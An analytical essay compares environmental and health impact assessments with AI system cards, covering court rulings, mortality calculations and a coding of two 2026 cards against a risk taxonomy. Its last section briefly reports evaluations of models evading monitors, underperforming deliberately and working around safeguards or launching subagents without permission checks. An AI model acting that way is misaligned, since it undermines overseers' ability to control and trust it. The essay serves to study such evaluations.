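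Part of the problem is that nobody is responsible for the total impact. None of the 68 statements proposed extra measures to reduce cumulative impacts, and Singh and colleagues suggest this may be because a developer controls only its own site. AI companies are in a similar position with diffuse harms. If workers lose skills because they use four companies' chatbots, each company can study its own users and conclude that its product made little difference.

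### Judging significance and choosing whom to ask

Assessors can also study an effect and then stop counting it as significant. In 19% of the statements, they rated impacts both before and after mitigation, meaning the steps a developer plans to take to reduce them. They first rated 447 impacts with planned mitigation as significant, but kept that rating for only 22 after taking the mitigation into account.

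Mitigation may well have solved many of these problems, but none of the 68 statements assessed both how well the measures would work and how uncertain that was. Some relied on measures, such as creating new fish habitat, that earlier research had shown could fail. Researchers had already studied how well such measures work, so difficulty of measurement explains little of this omission. Every statement relied on professional judgement for most or all of its ratings, and 69% didn't clearly explain the criteria behind them.

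Assessors call the things they choose to study "valued components", which might include a salmon population or a village's water supply. Assessors documented using a causal model for scoping in only three of the 68 statements. These models traced how a source of harm could reach a particular component. The other assessors may have had good reasons for their choices, but readers can't easily check them. The study also doesn't establish whether assessors preferred components for which they already had data. Such a preference would be the most direct evidence that measurability influences scoping.

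The choice of components also depends on whom assessors ask. Political groups took part in consultation for 97% of the statements, business groups for 88%, environmental groups for 70% and community organisations for 51%. Some groups may have had no stake in the project or no time to take part. Outside England and Wales, Indigenous groups took part in 58% of cases, but in every case from Canada and New Zealand, where the law strongly requires consulting them.

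For five of the seven New Zealand statements, teams of Māori participants identified the cultural values at risk and judged how the project would affect them. Damage to a community's relationship with a river is hard to score, and no instrument will detect it, but assessors included it because they gave the judgement to people who knew the subject. This is good evidence that an assessment can include harms that are hard to measure.

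### Finch v Surrey County Council

When a company wanted to extract oil from six wells over 20 years at Horse Hill in Surrey, England, assessors omitted a large effect that they could easily have calculated. Such omissions would be rare if measurability decided what assessors study.

At first, Surrey County Council told the company to consider the global warming potential of the oil and gas it would produce. The company argued that it should have to count only greenhouse gases released at the site, and the council later accepted a statement limited to those. The council approved the project in September 2019 without considering the emissions from burning the oil. Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the decision in court.

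Both sides agreed that people would inevitably burn the oil and that an established method could estimate the emissions. The council supplied an estimate as evidence, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024). The court ruled by three votes to two that the approval was unlawful because the assessment should have included these emissions.

Measurability can't explain this omission. The company's interest is an obvious alternative explanation, since counting only on-site emissions made the project look much cleaner. But the law was also disputed. The High Court had ruled that the omitted emissions were outside the scope of an EIA, and two Supreme Court justices agreed. Lord Sales argued in dissent that central government, not a local council, should deal with them through national policy. OpenAI used a similar argument when it removed persuasion from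 its framework and said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

The court's majority required an assessment partly because the emissions could "readily be estimated". It contrasted oil with steel, which can be used in cars, aircraft and many other products, so an assessor might reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate of the resulting emissions is possible. The ruling stops assessors from ignoring a certain and easily calculated effect, but leaves them more room to omit one that is hard to calculate. A rule for AI developers based on the same reasoning would have the same weakness.

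Even for oil, the simple calculation overstates how much a new project adds to emissions. The UK Supreme Court's judgment cites United Nations research finding that when one producer leaves oil in the ground, others make up part of the difference, so each barrel left undeveloped reduces world consumption by only 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run. For every 100 barrels from Horse Hill, a simple calculation would count the emissions from all 100, although the world would burn only 20 to 60 more barrels than it otherwise would have. That is still a substantial effect, and the simple figure was far better than the zero in the original assessment. But it was a proxy for the net increase in emissions, which depended on a much less certain economic estimate.

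### Seven County v Eagle County

A year later, the US Supreme Court considered how far an agency has to look beyond the project it is approving. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, produced a 3,600-page environmental impact statement. The board mentioned the effects of extra drilling in the basin and extra refining on the Gulf Coast but didn't fully analyse them, according to Law Week Colorado's *Supreme Court Reinstates Approval of Uinta Basin Railway*.

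An appeals court found these effects foreseeable, especially since the railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production, and cancelled the approval. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that an agency must study the effects of the project under review but needn't study separate projects that the first one encourages, particularly if the agency doesn't regulate them. Pollution from the project itself may still require study, even if it travels far downstream or appears years later. Agencies can choose to study more than the minimum, and courts should generally accept their decisions about where to stop.

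As in Surrey, the argument was mainly about responsibility, but the Horse Hill oil would come from the project itself, whereas the railway would carry oil that other companies had drilled. The British justices also unanimously rejected the idea that councils could reasonably disagree about whether the emissions were effects of the project, while the American court left much more to each agency's discretion.

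Three of the American justices reached the same result on narrower grounds. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the board could not legally reject the railway because of harm that other companies might do with the oil. She argued that NEPA requires agencies to consider an impact only if doing so would produce "information on which the agency could act", according to Hogan Lovells' *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County decision summary*.

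This is a sensible reason to leave an effect out of a study, and it doesn't depend on how easy the effect is to measure. But it would excuse AI developers from studying far less than it excused the board, because a developer can delay its own model, restrict who uses it or train it to behave differently, whereas the board can't refuse a railway because of the freight it would carry. A developer that learned its chatbot was making some users dependent could act on that information.

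Kranz and Perls also note that the court assumed other agencies would review the drilling and refining, but offered no evidence that they would. Congress and the agencies were considering changes that could exempt more projects from review. Kranz and Perls warn, too, that the ruling could blur the line between separate projects and one project that an agency has split up to make its effects look smaller. The White House council had told agencies to avoid the concept of cumulative effects as they rewrote their rules. Adding up the effects of several projects hadn't become any harder, so politics explains that change better than measurability does.

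### How fear of lawsuits buries what matters

The US Supreme Court's majority was also reacting to a real problem. It complained that strict judges had pushed agencies to "prepare ever longer" statements and had slowed or blocked many projects. An agency that expects strict review has good reason to write longer statements. Wedeking (2025), who welcomes the ruling, describes how a court could reject a statement because its data were too old or the agency hadn't examined one more alternative.

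Bond and colleagues report that American environmental impact statements averaged about 700 pages, although the rules set a limit of 150, or 300 for unusually complex projects. In the UK, statements for offshore wind farms had reached almost 10,000 pages by 2013. According to IEMA's *Delivering Proportionality in Impact Assessment* (2025), the statement for the first phase of HS2, a high-speed railway, was 50,000 pages long, compared with 900 for its 1990s predecessor. Nick Giesler, the report's guest editor, worked on both assessments. He says assessors understood the newer line's impacts in more depth, but that the older, simpler assessment was also highly effective.

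Reading the HS2 statement full time, at two minutes a page, would take about ten months. No minister or councillor will do that, so officials rely on summaries or on whatever they happen to notice, and an important warning on page 31,000 may have no influence.

The risk of losing a lawsuit gives assessors a reason to keep adding material. Suppose an unnecessary chapter costs £30,000 and losing a lawsuit would cost £2 million. The chapter is worth including if it lowers the chance of losing by more than 1.5 percentage points, even if officials learn nothing useful from it. IEMA's *Is EIA scoping in England effective?* reports that many consultants working for developers also find it cheaper to assess an extra topic than to persuade everyone to drop it.

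This defensive approach can backfire, because the lawyers who challenge British statements often look for inconsistencies, and a longer document is likely to contain more of them. UK law on EIA has changed little since it was introduced in 1988, so new legal requirements can't account for most of the growth.

Extra pages in an assessment don't necessarily fill the important gaps. Snell and Cowell found that people who fear a lawsuit fall back on standard topics. The Utah railway's impact statement ran to thousands of pages, but the appeals court still considered it too brief on drilling and refining. An AI developer could likewise add five more toxicity benchmarks to a system card without learning anything about dependence.

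Congress tried to shorten American environmental impact documents in 2023 by writing page limits into NEPA and giving agencies two years to finish, as Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* explains. But a page limit doesn't help assessors decide what to cut, and they might drop the uncertain effects first, because these take the most space to explain and produce the least definite results.

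Bond and colleagues propose changing the incentives instead. They suggest leaving out chapters on effects that other laws already control, such as pollution that needs a separate permit. They would also charge developers an annual fee for each part of the environment the assessment covers, and use the money to manage the impacts. The fee would give developers a reason to argue for covering fewer parts.

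The obvious danger is that they would try to remove serious effects as well as trivial ones. Bond and colleagues would let officials make the final decision and keep the threat of legal action, but that threat brings back some of the fear that made the statements so long. They describe the proposal as an untested thought piece.

A simpler remedy is to separate the main findings from the supporting detail. Giesler says one team did this for a public transport scheme between Cambourne and Cambridge. The team used skilled editors to produce a single main statement of less than 150 pages, rather than joining chapters by many authors, and put the more technical material in separate reports.

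## What health impact assessment shows about available tools and data

Health impact assessors sometimes start with a method, whereas environmental assessors usually start with a project, such as a mine or a railway, and then look for ways to study its effects. Ready-made software such as AirQ can estimate how many deaths air pollution causes in a city, but much less is available for predicting whether a new road will isolate the people who live near it. If ease of measurement influences which effects assessors choose to study, those who start with a method can be expected to cover a narrower range than those who start with a project.

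### Step-by-step and research-driven assessments

*Prospects and Perspectives of Health Impact Assessment* (Lamprecht, Erlanger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 1,019 journal articles on HIA from June 2007 to January 2023. It classed the 531 that presented an actual assessment as either step-by-step or research-driven. In a step-by-step assessment, a team tries to inform a decision, involves the people with a stake in it and works through the usual stages from screening to monitoring. Research-driven assessments come mainly from researchers' own interests, and most have no direct link to a decision about a particular project. A typical one compares a city's current death toll with the toll if its air were cleaner.

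Only 71 of the 531 assessments were step-by-step, including 31 on projects or plans and 20 on policies. Step-by-step assessments generally take a broad view of what might affect people's health. The other 460 were research-driven, and most of these were calculations, mainly about air pollution. Lamprecht and colleagues say that such work often involves only running a ready-made model and usually covers only a few health outcomes.

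Comparing these two groups is the closest available test of whether tools determine an assessment's scope. Both are presented as assessments of health effects and could cover the same long list of effects, but the research-driven assessments often start with a model, while the others start with a decision. The research-driven assessments cover a narrower range of effects, as we would expect if ease of measurement influences what gets assessed.

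It's still a weak test, because the two groups have different aims. A researcher counting deaths from air pollution has no reason to study isolation, and may have chosen AirQ to study air pollution rather than studying air pollution because AirQ was available. Step-by-step teams also talk to residents, who might widen the scope whatever tools the team has. The comparison of breadth is a general description, not a count of the outcomes in each assessment. Lamprecht and colleagues also classed some broad assessments as research-driven because the assessors hadn't followed the standard steps.

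Many step-by-step assessments also never reach a journal, because the assessors may lack the time or money to publish, or the company that paid for the work may keep it confidential. If the published ones are unusually thorough, the difference in breadth is smaller than it looks. Assessments made for a decision can be narrow. In Italy, according to *Health Impact Assessment Practice and Potential for Integration* (2014), assessors who included health in a mandatory environmental assessment tended to define health narrowly and use little data.

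The number of research-driven articles rose from five in 2008 to 70 in 2022, while step-by-step articles showed no clear trend. Lamprecht and colleagues think researchers now apply the name "health impact assessment" too freely, including to modelling studies that have little to do with its original purpose. The rise could therefore reflect a change in labelling rather than a drift toward narrower assessments.

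HEAT, a World Health Organization (WHO) calculator for the health effects of walking and cycling, is a clearer example of a tool limiting the scope, because it counts only deaths. *The Health Economic Assessment Tool (HEAT) for walking and cycling*, a review of ten years of its use, acknowledges ample evidence that active travel also affects illness, but explains that including illness would conflict with the aim of keeping the tool simple. A council that relies on HEAT alone will miss any diabetes or depression that a cycle path prevents, even though researchers could estimate these effects.

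### Calculating deaths from a new road

Suppose a council plans a road that would raise the average level of fine particles in the air by 1 microgram per cubic metre for 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 would otherwise die each year. To estimate the extra deaths, an assessor also needs a relative risk, which is the death rate at a higher exposure divided by the rate at a lower one. *Expert perspectives on exposure-response functions for urban health policy* (Williams, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent pooled estimate of 1.095 for each additional 10 micrograms, which means a 9.5% higher death rate.

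If $D$ is the number of deaths without the road, $R$ is the relative risk for 10 micrograms and $\Delta$ is the increase in particles, the extra deaths each year are

$$D\left(R^{\Delta/10} - 1\right) = 1000\left(1.095^{0.1} - 1\right) \approx 9.1$$

Two earlier pooled estimates of the relative risk, 1.08 and 1.062, would give 7.7 and 6.0 deaths. The newest estimate gives about 50% more deaths for the same road than the lowest one does.

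The arithmetic takes a minute only because other people spent decades producing the inputs. Engineers built the models that predict how particles spread, governments register deaths, and epidemiologists followed large groups of people for years to estimate the relative risk. Scientists also had to establish that the particles cause, or probably cause, the deaths. If any of these inputs is missing for an effect, the model can't include it, however serious the effect is.

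Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues (2024), in *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies*, observe that many "risk assessments" by national agencies identify a hazard without estimating its effect on the population, for example because there are no reliable figures for how the effect changes with the dose. They add that a recent worldwide assessment of 87 risk factors and combinations of them included air pollutants and lead but hardly any other chemicals outside the workplace. Meanwhile, forecasters expect production of synthetic chemicals to triple between 2010 and 2050.

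### Other effects of the same road

The road would add particles to the air and bring noise and accidents. It might also cut residents off from shops and friends on the other side, which transport researchers call community severance.

| Effect | Measure of exposure | Figure linking exposure to health | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | Models and monitors | Well-established relative risks | Often calculated |
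| Traffic injuries | Distance driven | Accidents per kilometre | Sometimes calculated |
| Traffic noise | Noise maps of uneven quality | Relative risks for several illnesses | Calculated less often than air pollution |
| Severance | An index recently built for New York | First estimates for mental health in 2026 | Discussed, if mentioned |
| Loss of well-being | Surveys with differing scales | No standard figure | Usually left out |

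Some experts openly choose which effects to examine based on the available evidence. In *Quantitative Health Impact Assessment of Environmental Exposures Linked to Urban Transport*, Woodcock, Tatah and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop of 30 specialists. They describe a framework with 14 pathways from transport to illness and death, but examine only five subjects in detail: air pollution, noise, heat, green and blue spaces (parks and water), and physical activity. They chose these because systematic reviews had already established how they affect health and how planning affects people's exposure to them. Severance, where roads or traffic divide communities, came up at the workshop but didn't get its own section.

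Traffic injuries didn't get one either, and lack of evidence can't be the reason. *Assessing the unintended health impacts of road transport policies and interventions* (Thomson, Jepson and colleagues, 2008) gathered systematic reviews on transport and health, and all but three concerned ways to reduce injuries. The workshop's focus on environmental exposures is a more likely explanation.

Noise gets less attention than air pollution partly because it kills fewer people. Woodcock and colleagues cite European estimates of 12,000 premature deaths a year from noise and 239,000 from fine particles. But noise also chronically and severely annoys an estimated 22 million Europeans, which a count of deaths leaves out.

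Severance shows how long an effect can remain outside the models. Thomson and colleagues found very little research on it in 2008. One American study had found that fewer people crossed a new road through their neighbourhood, even 30 years later, but it didn't show what happened to their health. *Experiences of connectivity and severance in the wake of a new motorway* (2018) still reported little evidence of a direct link to health, and attributed this to a shortage of studies and the difficulty of proving cause.

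In April 2026, Benavides, Cohen and colleagues published what they believe is the first study of severance and mental health, *Community severance and mental health-related hospital visits in New York City*. They first had to build an index of severance from data on roads, traffic and pedestrian facilities, which they then compared with hospital visits in 176 postal areas. An increase in severance from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with 13% more visits related to schizophrenia (95% confidence interval 0% to 27%). Visits for anxiety and mood disorders also increased with severance, but those confidence intervals included zero.

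The index supplies the missing measure of exposure, so an assessor could now put severance into a calculation much like the one for particles. The typical New York area had ten schizophrenia-related visits per 10,000 people each year. At that rate, the 100,000 people near the imaginary road would have 100 visits a year. If the road increased severance by the same amount, the model would predict 13 more visits, with a range from 0 to 27. But Benavides and colleagues compared different areas and didn't follow any of them before and after a new road, so they can't show that severance caused the visits, and the evidence of cause is still thin.

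Researchers in Glasgow ran a before-and-after study of an eight-kilometre motorway extension that opened in 2011 through a mostly deprived part of the city. They surveyed 365 residents in 2005 and again in 2013. According to *Effects of living near an urban motorway* (2017), the mental well-being of people near the new road fell by 3.6 points relative to people further away, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.6. Assessors can therefore measure this kind of harm, but here it took eight years, and the result came after the motorway had opened.

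### How many assessments contain numbers

Calculation appears to be less common in HIAs than the growth of research-driven work could suggest. Veerman, Barendregt and Mackenbach (2005), in *Quantitative health impact assessment*, looked beyond journals and collected 98 assessments made before a decision, most of them British. Only 17 estimated how much a policy or project would change people's exposure to something that affects health, and 16 of those also estimated the resulting effect on health. Five did this for everything the assessors had identified as relevant.

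The effects these assessments quantified fit the measurability explanation well. Fourteen of the 16 calculated only the effects of direct causes, such as pollution and traffic. Five assessments estimated how many jobs a plan would create, but only one used that estimate to calculate an effect on health. Veerman and colleagues suggest a good reason for this. A given dose of a chemical has much the same effect anywhere, but unemployment in Russia isn't the same as unemployment in Germany, so a figure from one country may be wrong for another. Dependence on a chatbot is probably similar, since its effects may differ between a lonely teenager and a busy accountant.

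Yet in the same review, assessors could still include effects that they didn't quantify, although measurability decided which effects got a number. They carried out 81 of the 98 assessments without estimating exposure. In 11 of the 16 assessments that did calculate health effects, they also named relevant factors that they hadn't quantified.

### Mental health and inequality

Mental health gets little attention even in assessments that don't depend on a model. *The effectiveness of health appraisal processes currently in addressing health and wellbeing* (Gray, Carmichael and colleagues, 2011) reviewed evidence on 135 assessments of local and regional plans, 100 of them from a single Danish summary. Health impact assessments covered health more fully than environmental appraisals did, but mental health was underdeveloped in both.

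Lack of data is part of the reason. Woodcock and colleagues note that well-being data are less available and less consistent than death records. But assessors do have methods they could use. *Mental Health and Mental Wellbeing Impact Assessment Frameworks* (2022) found five, though only 15 articles about them. In Chicago, for example, assessors worked with residents to map how a change in the rules on vacant buildings might lead to depression, anxiety or drug abuse. This method produces a diagram of the reasoning instead of a number of deaths, so its results are hard to combine with an air pollution model.

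Inequality is fairly easy to calculate, even though it is neglected. Suppose half of the 100,000 people near the new road live in a poor district with 700 deaths a year, and the rest live in a richer one with 300. If particle levels rise equally in both, the formula gives 6.4 extra deaths in the poor district and 2.7 in the richer one. The same formula works for both districts, so the assessor only needs separate death figures for each.

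*Exploring methods to assess environmental health inequalities in health impact assessments* (Properzi, Coa and colleagues, 2025) identifies 25 journal studies and eight guidance documents that dealt with inequality. Five of the studies calculated how deaths from exposures such as pollution, heat and lack of green space varied with income, education or deprivation. Most of the others relied on surveys, interviews or group discussions. Such work is the exception, and Woodcock and colleagues call the neglect of equity a major gap in most assessments. Many places already publish deaths and deprivation by area, so lack of data seems a poor excuse for reporting total harm without showing who bears it.

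The simple calculation uses one relative risk for everybody, so it assumes that the same increase in pollution raises a poor person's risk by the same percentage as a rich person's. Assessors would need studies of each group to check this assumption, and those are much scarcer.

### Letting the data decide

Poor data can also prevent an assessment. Thondoo, Rojas-Rueda and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic Literature Review of Health Impact Assessments in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, found 57 published assessments, from only 26 of the 156 countries they considered. Forty-one of the assessments were purely quantitative, and 26 concerned air pollution. Seven involved local people or other stakeholders, and none of those seven was purely quantitative.

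The teams often had to borrow data. One used figures from Bangladesh to estimate the effects of indoor air pollution in rural China, and another filled gaps in Kenyan data with disease figures from Uganda. Some reported that unsuitable data had restricted which health outcomes they could study. This is direct evidence that data can determine what an assessment covers.

Thondoo and colleagues recommend that in these countries the availability and quality of data should "dictate whether a HIA is conducted or not". This reflects a sensible worry that a model fed bad data can give officials a precise but badly wrong answer. They also advise assessors to check the data early, to leave time to plan for gaps, and to consider a quicker kind of assessment if it suits the data better.

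As a general rule, though, not assessing harms when data are missing would leave people unprotected where protection matters most. Low- and middle-income countries have about 90% of the world's road deaths, yet Thondoo and colleagues found no published health impact assessment of urban transport planning anywhere in Africa. If missing data are a reason not to assess, nobody has much reason to collect them. The review includes eight qualitative assessments and eight with mixed methods, so assessment can go ahead even when numbers are scarce. An AI developer that followed the rule would put off studying loss of skill until somebody else had measured it.

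### The case for quantification

Numbers are still useful. Veerman and colleagues argue that knowing the size of an effect helps officials separate the main issues from the details and see the trade-offs. An effect without a number can also be left out of later analysis. Large transport projects in the EU and the UK must have a cost-benefit analysis, which converts effects into money, and Woodcock and colleagues warn that omitting mental health and well-being can bias the result.

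Dannenberg (2016), in *Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessments*, combined five evaluations covering about 200 HIAs and found that some had directly influenced officials' decisions. But he credits success to factors such as good timing and involving the people concerned, and the finding applies to HIAs in general, so it doesn't show that officials find calculations more persuasive than descriptions in words.

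Assumptions are also easier to see when an estimate is numerical. Suppose the air in the imaginary town already contains 12 micrograms of fine particles. Pollution accounts for about 18 of the town's 1,000 yearly deaths if the baseline is the WHO's old guideline of 10, and about 62 if it is the current guideline of 5. Anyone who reads the calculation can see that only the guideline changed. In one assessment that Veerman and colleagues reviewed, the author estimated truck casualties in Cameroon by multiplying an American accident rate by ten. That's crude, but a critic can argue that the multiplier should be five or 20, which is harder to do with a statement that the risk is "moderate".

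Rigaud and colleagues point out that a weak effect can do more damage than a strong one if many more people are exposed to it. This is the strongest reason to quantify harms, particularly diffuse ones. In a population where 1% of people die each year, raising the death rate by half for 1,000 people causes five extra deaths, while raising it by 1% for a million people causes 100. Someone who studied a few individuals would notice the first effect and almost certainly miss the second.

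## Checking current system cards for the same faults

Impact assessors have repeated a few mistakes so often that a reader can check a system card for the same ones by asking seven questions.

1. Did the available tests set the scope, as ready-made models can in health impact assessment?
2. Does the study stop at one model, ignoring the cumulative effects of many?
3. Are indirect and delayed effects missing, like acid drainage decades after a mine closes?
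4. Are effects on different groups missing?
5. Are exclusions unexplained?
6. Did the assessed party set the scope alone?
7. Do many tests of small matters crowd out large ones, as can happen in a 50,000-page impact statement?

### Two system cards and 24 kinds of harm

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos.

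The table compares both cards with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* groups them into seven broader domains. A harm counts as "tested" if the card names an evaluation relevant to it, "mentioned" if the card only refers to it or to a precaution against it, and "absent" otherwise. The coding uses each card's summary, opening sections and headings. For OpenAI's card, it stops before the detailed Preparedness assessment, which covers the company's tracked categories. A harm coded "absent" may therefore be discussed elsewhere in the card.

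| Subdomain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | Tested: BBQ, political even-handedness | Absent | Benchmark scores |
| Toxic content | Tested: harmful requests, child safety | Tested: difficult conversations, harmful images | Share of safe responses |
| Unequal performance across groups | Tested: exam questions in several languages | Absent | Scores by language |
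| Loss of privacy | Mentioned: limits on web crawling | Mentioned: filtering of training data | None |
| Security weaknesses | Tested: hidden malicious instructions, attempts to bypass safeguards | Tested: the same | Share of attacks resisted |
| False information | Tested: factual questions | Tested: cases that users flagged | Accuracy or error rates |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | Absent | Absent | None |
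| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Tested: simulated influence campaigns, election integrity | Absent | Scores against simulated targets |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Tested: hacking tasks, biology tasks | Tested: hacking capability, weapons-related prompts | Scores and threshold decisions |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Mentioned: a manipulation threshold | Tested: requests that an agent commit fraud | Share of safe actions |
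| Overreliance and unsafe use | Tested: conversations about suicide and disordered eating | Tested: self-harm, emotional reliance | Share of acceptable responses |
| Loss of human agency | Absent | Absent | None |
| Power centralisation | Absent | Absent | None |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Mentioned: data workers' pay and conditions | Absent | None |
| Devaluation of human effort | Absent | Absent | None |
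| Competitive dynamics | Absent | Absent | None |
| Governance failure | Absent | Absent | None |
| Environmental harm | Absent | Absent | None |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Tested: simulated scenarios, monitoring of staff use | Tested: traps, simulated coding work | Rates of misconduct |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tested: AI research, covert side tasks | Tested: evading monitors, deliberate underperformance | Success rates and threshold decisions |
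| Lack of capability or robustness | Tested: dozens of skill benchmarks | Tested: health questions, office tasks | Benchmark scores |
| Lack of transparency | Tested: analysis of model internals | Tested: whether monitors can spot misconduct | Detection rates and descriptions |
| AI welfare and rights | Tested: interviews, preferences, signs of distress | Absent | Self-ratings and frequencies |
| Multi-agent risks | Mentioned: subagents launched without permission checks | Tested: contact with outside agents | Rates of unwanted contact |

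By this count, Anthropic tested 13 subdomains, mentioned four others and left out seven. OpenAI tested 11, mentioned one other and left out 12. Nine subdomains had a test in both cards, and seven appeared in neither.

Another reader could reasonably change several codes. Anthropic's mental-health tests concern crises more than reliance on a chatbot, and a language isn't the same as a social group, so a strict reader might downgrade both codes to "mentioned" and lower Anthropic's total to 11. A generous reader might count its tests on influence campaigns as a test of manipulation and its benchmarks for teams of AI agents as a test of multi-agent risks, which would raise the total to 15. OpenAI's main safety benchmark draws on conversations from several categories of content, and a reader who credited each category separately might find a test for privacy or disinformation there.

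None of these changes affects the largest gap, which is in the repository's socioeconomic and environmental domain. Neither card reports a test for any of the domain's six subdomains, which range from power centralisation to environmental harm. The one arguable exception is Anthropic's set of benchmarks for office and legal work, which bear on employment, but Anthropic presents them as measures of what the model can do for customers.

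### Difficult subjects that get a lot of space

Ease of measurement does not fully determine how much space a subject gets. Alignment is hard to measure because testers have to detect intentions that a capable model might conceal, yet it has the longest chapter in Anthropic's card, at 49 of roughly 210 pages. BBQ, the ready-made bias benchmark, gets about three. OpenAI gives about 23 pages to alignment and another 28 to monitorability, which is how well people or other software can detect misconduct from a model's written reasoning and actions.

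Both companies invented proxies to measure the subject, producing figures that no standard benchmark would have given. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from its own staff's use and counted how often a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra about half as many times as it flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic monitored outputs from real internal use and found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards or launched subagents without permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of them.

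Recent incidents help explain this effort. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the company had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests. As with sycophancy in 2025, measurement improved after concern had arisen.

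AI welfare is an even clearer exception. Nobody knows how to check whether a model has any welfare at all, yet Anthropic gives the subject 27 pages. It interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, recorded which tasks it preferred and counted expressions of distress during training. The model often added that it might be answering positively only because of its training, and Anthropic reported that doubt along with the answers. A developer that publishes such uncertain evidence about its model can't easily argue that it needs a mature test before it can cover loss of skill among users.

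OpenAI now also tests for emotional reliance, which wasn't part of its release process in spring 2025. The Astra card includes it among six categories tested for users under 18, and Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. These tests check whether the model's answers follow OpenAI's rules for teenagers, not whether any teenager became less dependent on the model.

Several subjects that are easier to measure are missing. Neither card gives a figure for energy use. Privacy appears only in descriptions of the training data, although outsiders have published many privacy evaluations. OpenAI could have run BBQ, a bias benchmark, in much less time than it spent on monitorability.

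The risks covered in the two cards also differ from those governments tend to write about. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate a collection of AI governance documents against the same taxonomy. The five subdomains that appeared in the fewest documents were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, power centralisation and environmental harm. Anthropic's tests covered AI welfare and OpenAI's covered multi-agent risks, but neither card includes the other three. Those three depend heavily on how society uses AI, whereas testers can study welfare and interactions between agents by observing a model.

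That suggests a narrower version of the measurability explanation, in which developers will build elaborate tests for a difficult subject if they can run them on the model itself. Nearly every result in the table describes a model's output or behaviour. The main exception is Anthropic's attempt to measure how much its models speed up its own research, for which it can use internal records.

A weak test can also stay in use because there isn't a better one. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training run a simulated influence campaign, and it scored in the range associated with the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seemed too easy to separate strong models. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported results from its influence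 campaign evaluation. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped two tests of hidden malicious instructions once recent models had almost perfect scores.

### Effects that build up across models and over time

Both cards mostly judge a new model against earlier ones from the same company. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. The later card reports that Opus 5.5 also did slightly worse than Opus 5 on such requests, and it describes the new model's overall safety performance as "broadly comparable".

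Such comparisons can hide a gradual decline, just as separate assessments can hide the loss of a wetland. Suppose the share of safe answers falls by half a percentage point in each of six releases. In each card, the developer could truthfully call the new model comparable to the last one, even though the total fall would be three points. The two Claude results don't establish such a trend because they compare different models, but ruling one out would require scores from the same test over several releases. OpenAI warns that changes to its tests and grading make scores from older cards hard to compare directly.

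Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several models, including some the company hadn't released. It comes closer to a cumulative assessment, but it still covers only one company. Neither card considers what happens when millions of people use Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for the same kind of work. OpenAI's multi-agent tests check whether Astra seeks out or responds to messages from outside agents, which is useful but much narrower.

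System cards cover delayed effects a little better. OpenAI's tests include conversations in which no single message reveals that someone may be planning self-harm or violence, and it also tests a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. These tests go beyond the isolated prompts that dominate the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed. But they are designed to detect danger that already exists, not the model's own influence on a person over many months.

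Developers pay serious attention to indirect effects when those effects threaten their own safety plans. To judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, Anthropic needs to consider what its staff achieve with the model as well as its test scores. For Opus 5.5, it found no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. A hospital could similarly check whether its doctors work better or worse after a year with an AI tool, although it would need to separate the tool's effect from other changes.

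### Who is affected and who chose the tests

OpenAI considers teenagers in more detail than any other group. It ran the tests with protections for under-18s switched on, which makes sense for checking whether those protections work. In practice, the protections depend on OpenAI knowing or correctly predicting that a user is under 18. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult would be treated differently, so the scores don't describe every teenager's experience.

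Anthropic checks for stereotypes with BBQ and compares performance in different languages. Neither test shows whether the model harms some groups more than others, such as poor or disabled people. A developer may not know its users' incomes and may have good privacy reasons not to ask. It could still recruit volunteers from different groups, or test the same request written in the styles that different people use.

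The developers explain the limits of the tests they ran much better than they explain their choice of tests. Anthropic's card has a section on possible blind spots in its automated behavioural audit and another on the reliability of its alignment assessment. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations and said that finding no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere. Neither summary lists the harms the company considered and rejected. Anthropic's risk report has sections on matters outside its scope and on whether its list of threats is sufficient, but these concern misalignment and don't explain why energy use is missing.

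Outsiders contributed to both cards, mostly on subjects the companies were already testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself. OpenAI's card includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, as well as work with the security company Gray Swan on hidden malicious instructions.

METR (2026) describes the terms of such work in more detail in its summary for Claude Opus 5.5. It worked under an unpaid agreement limited to AI research and development, and had access to the model for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR states that it didn't try to assess whether the model was aligned or whether it complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Someone who knew only that METR had tested the model might assume a much broader review.

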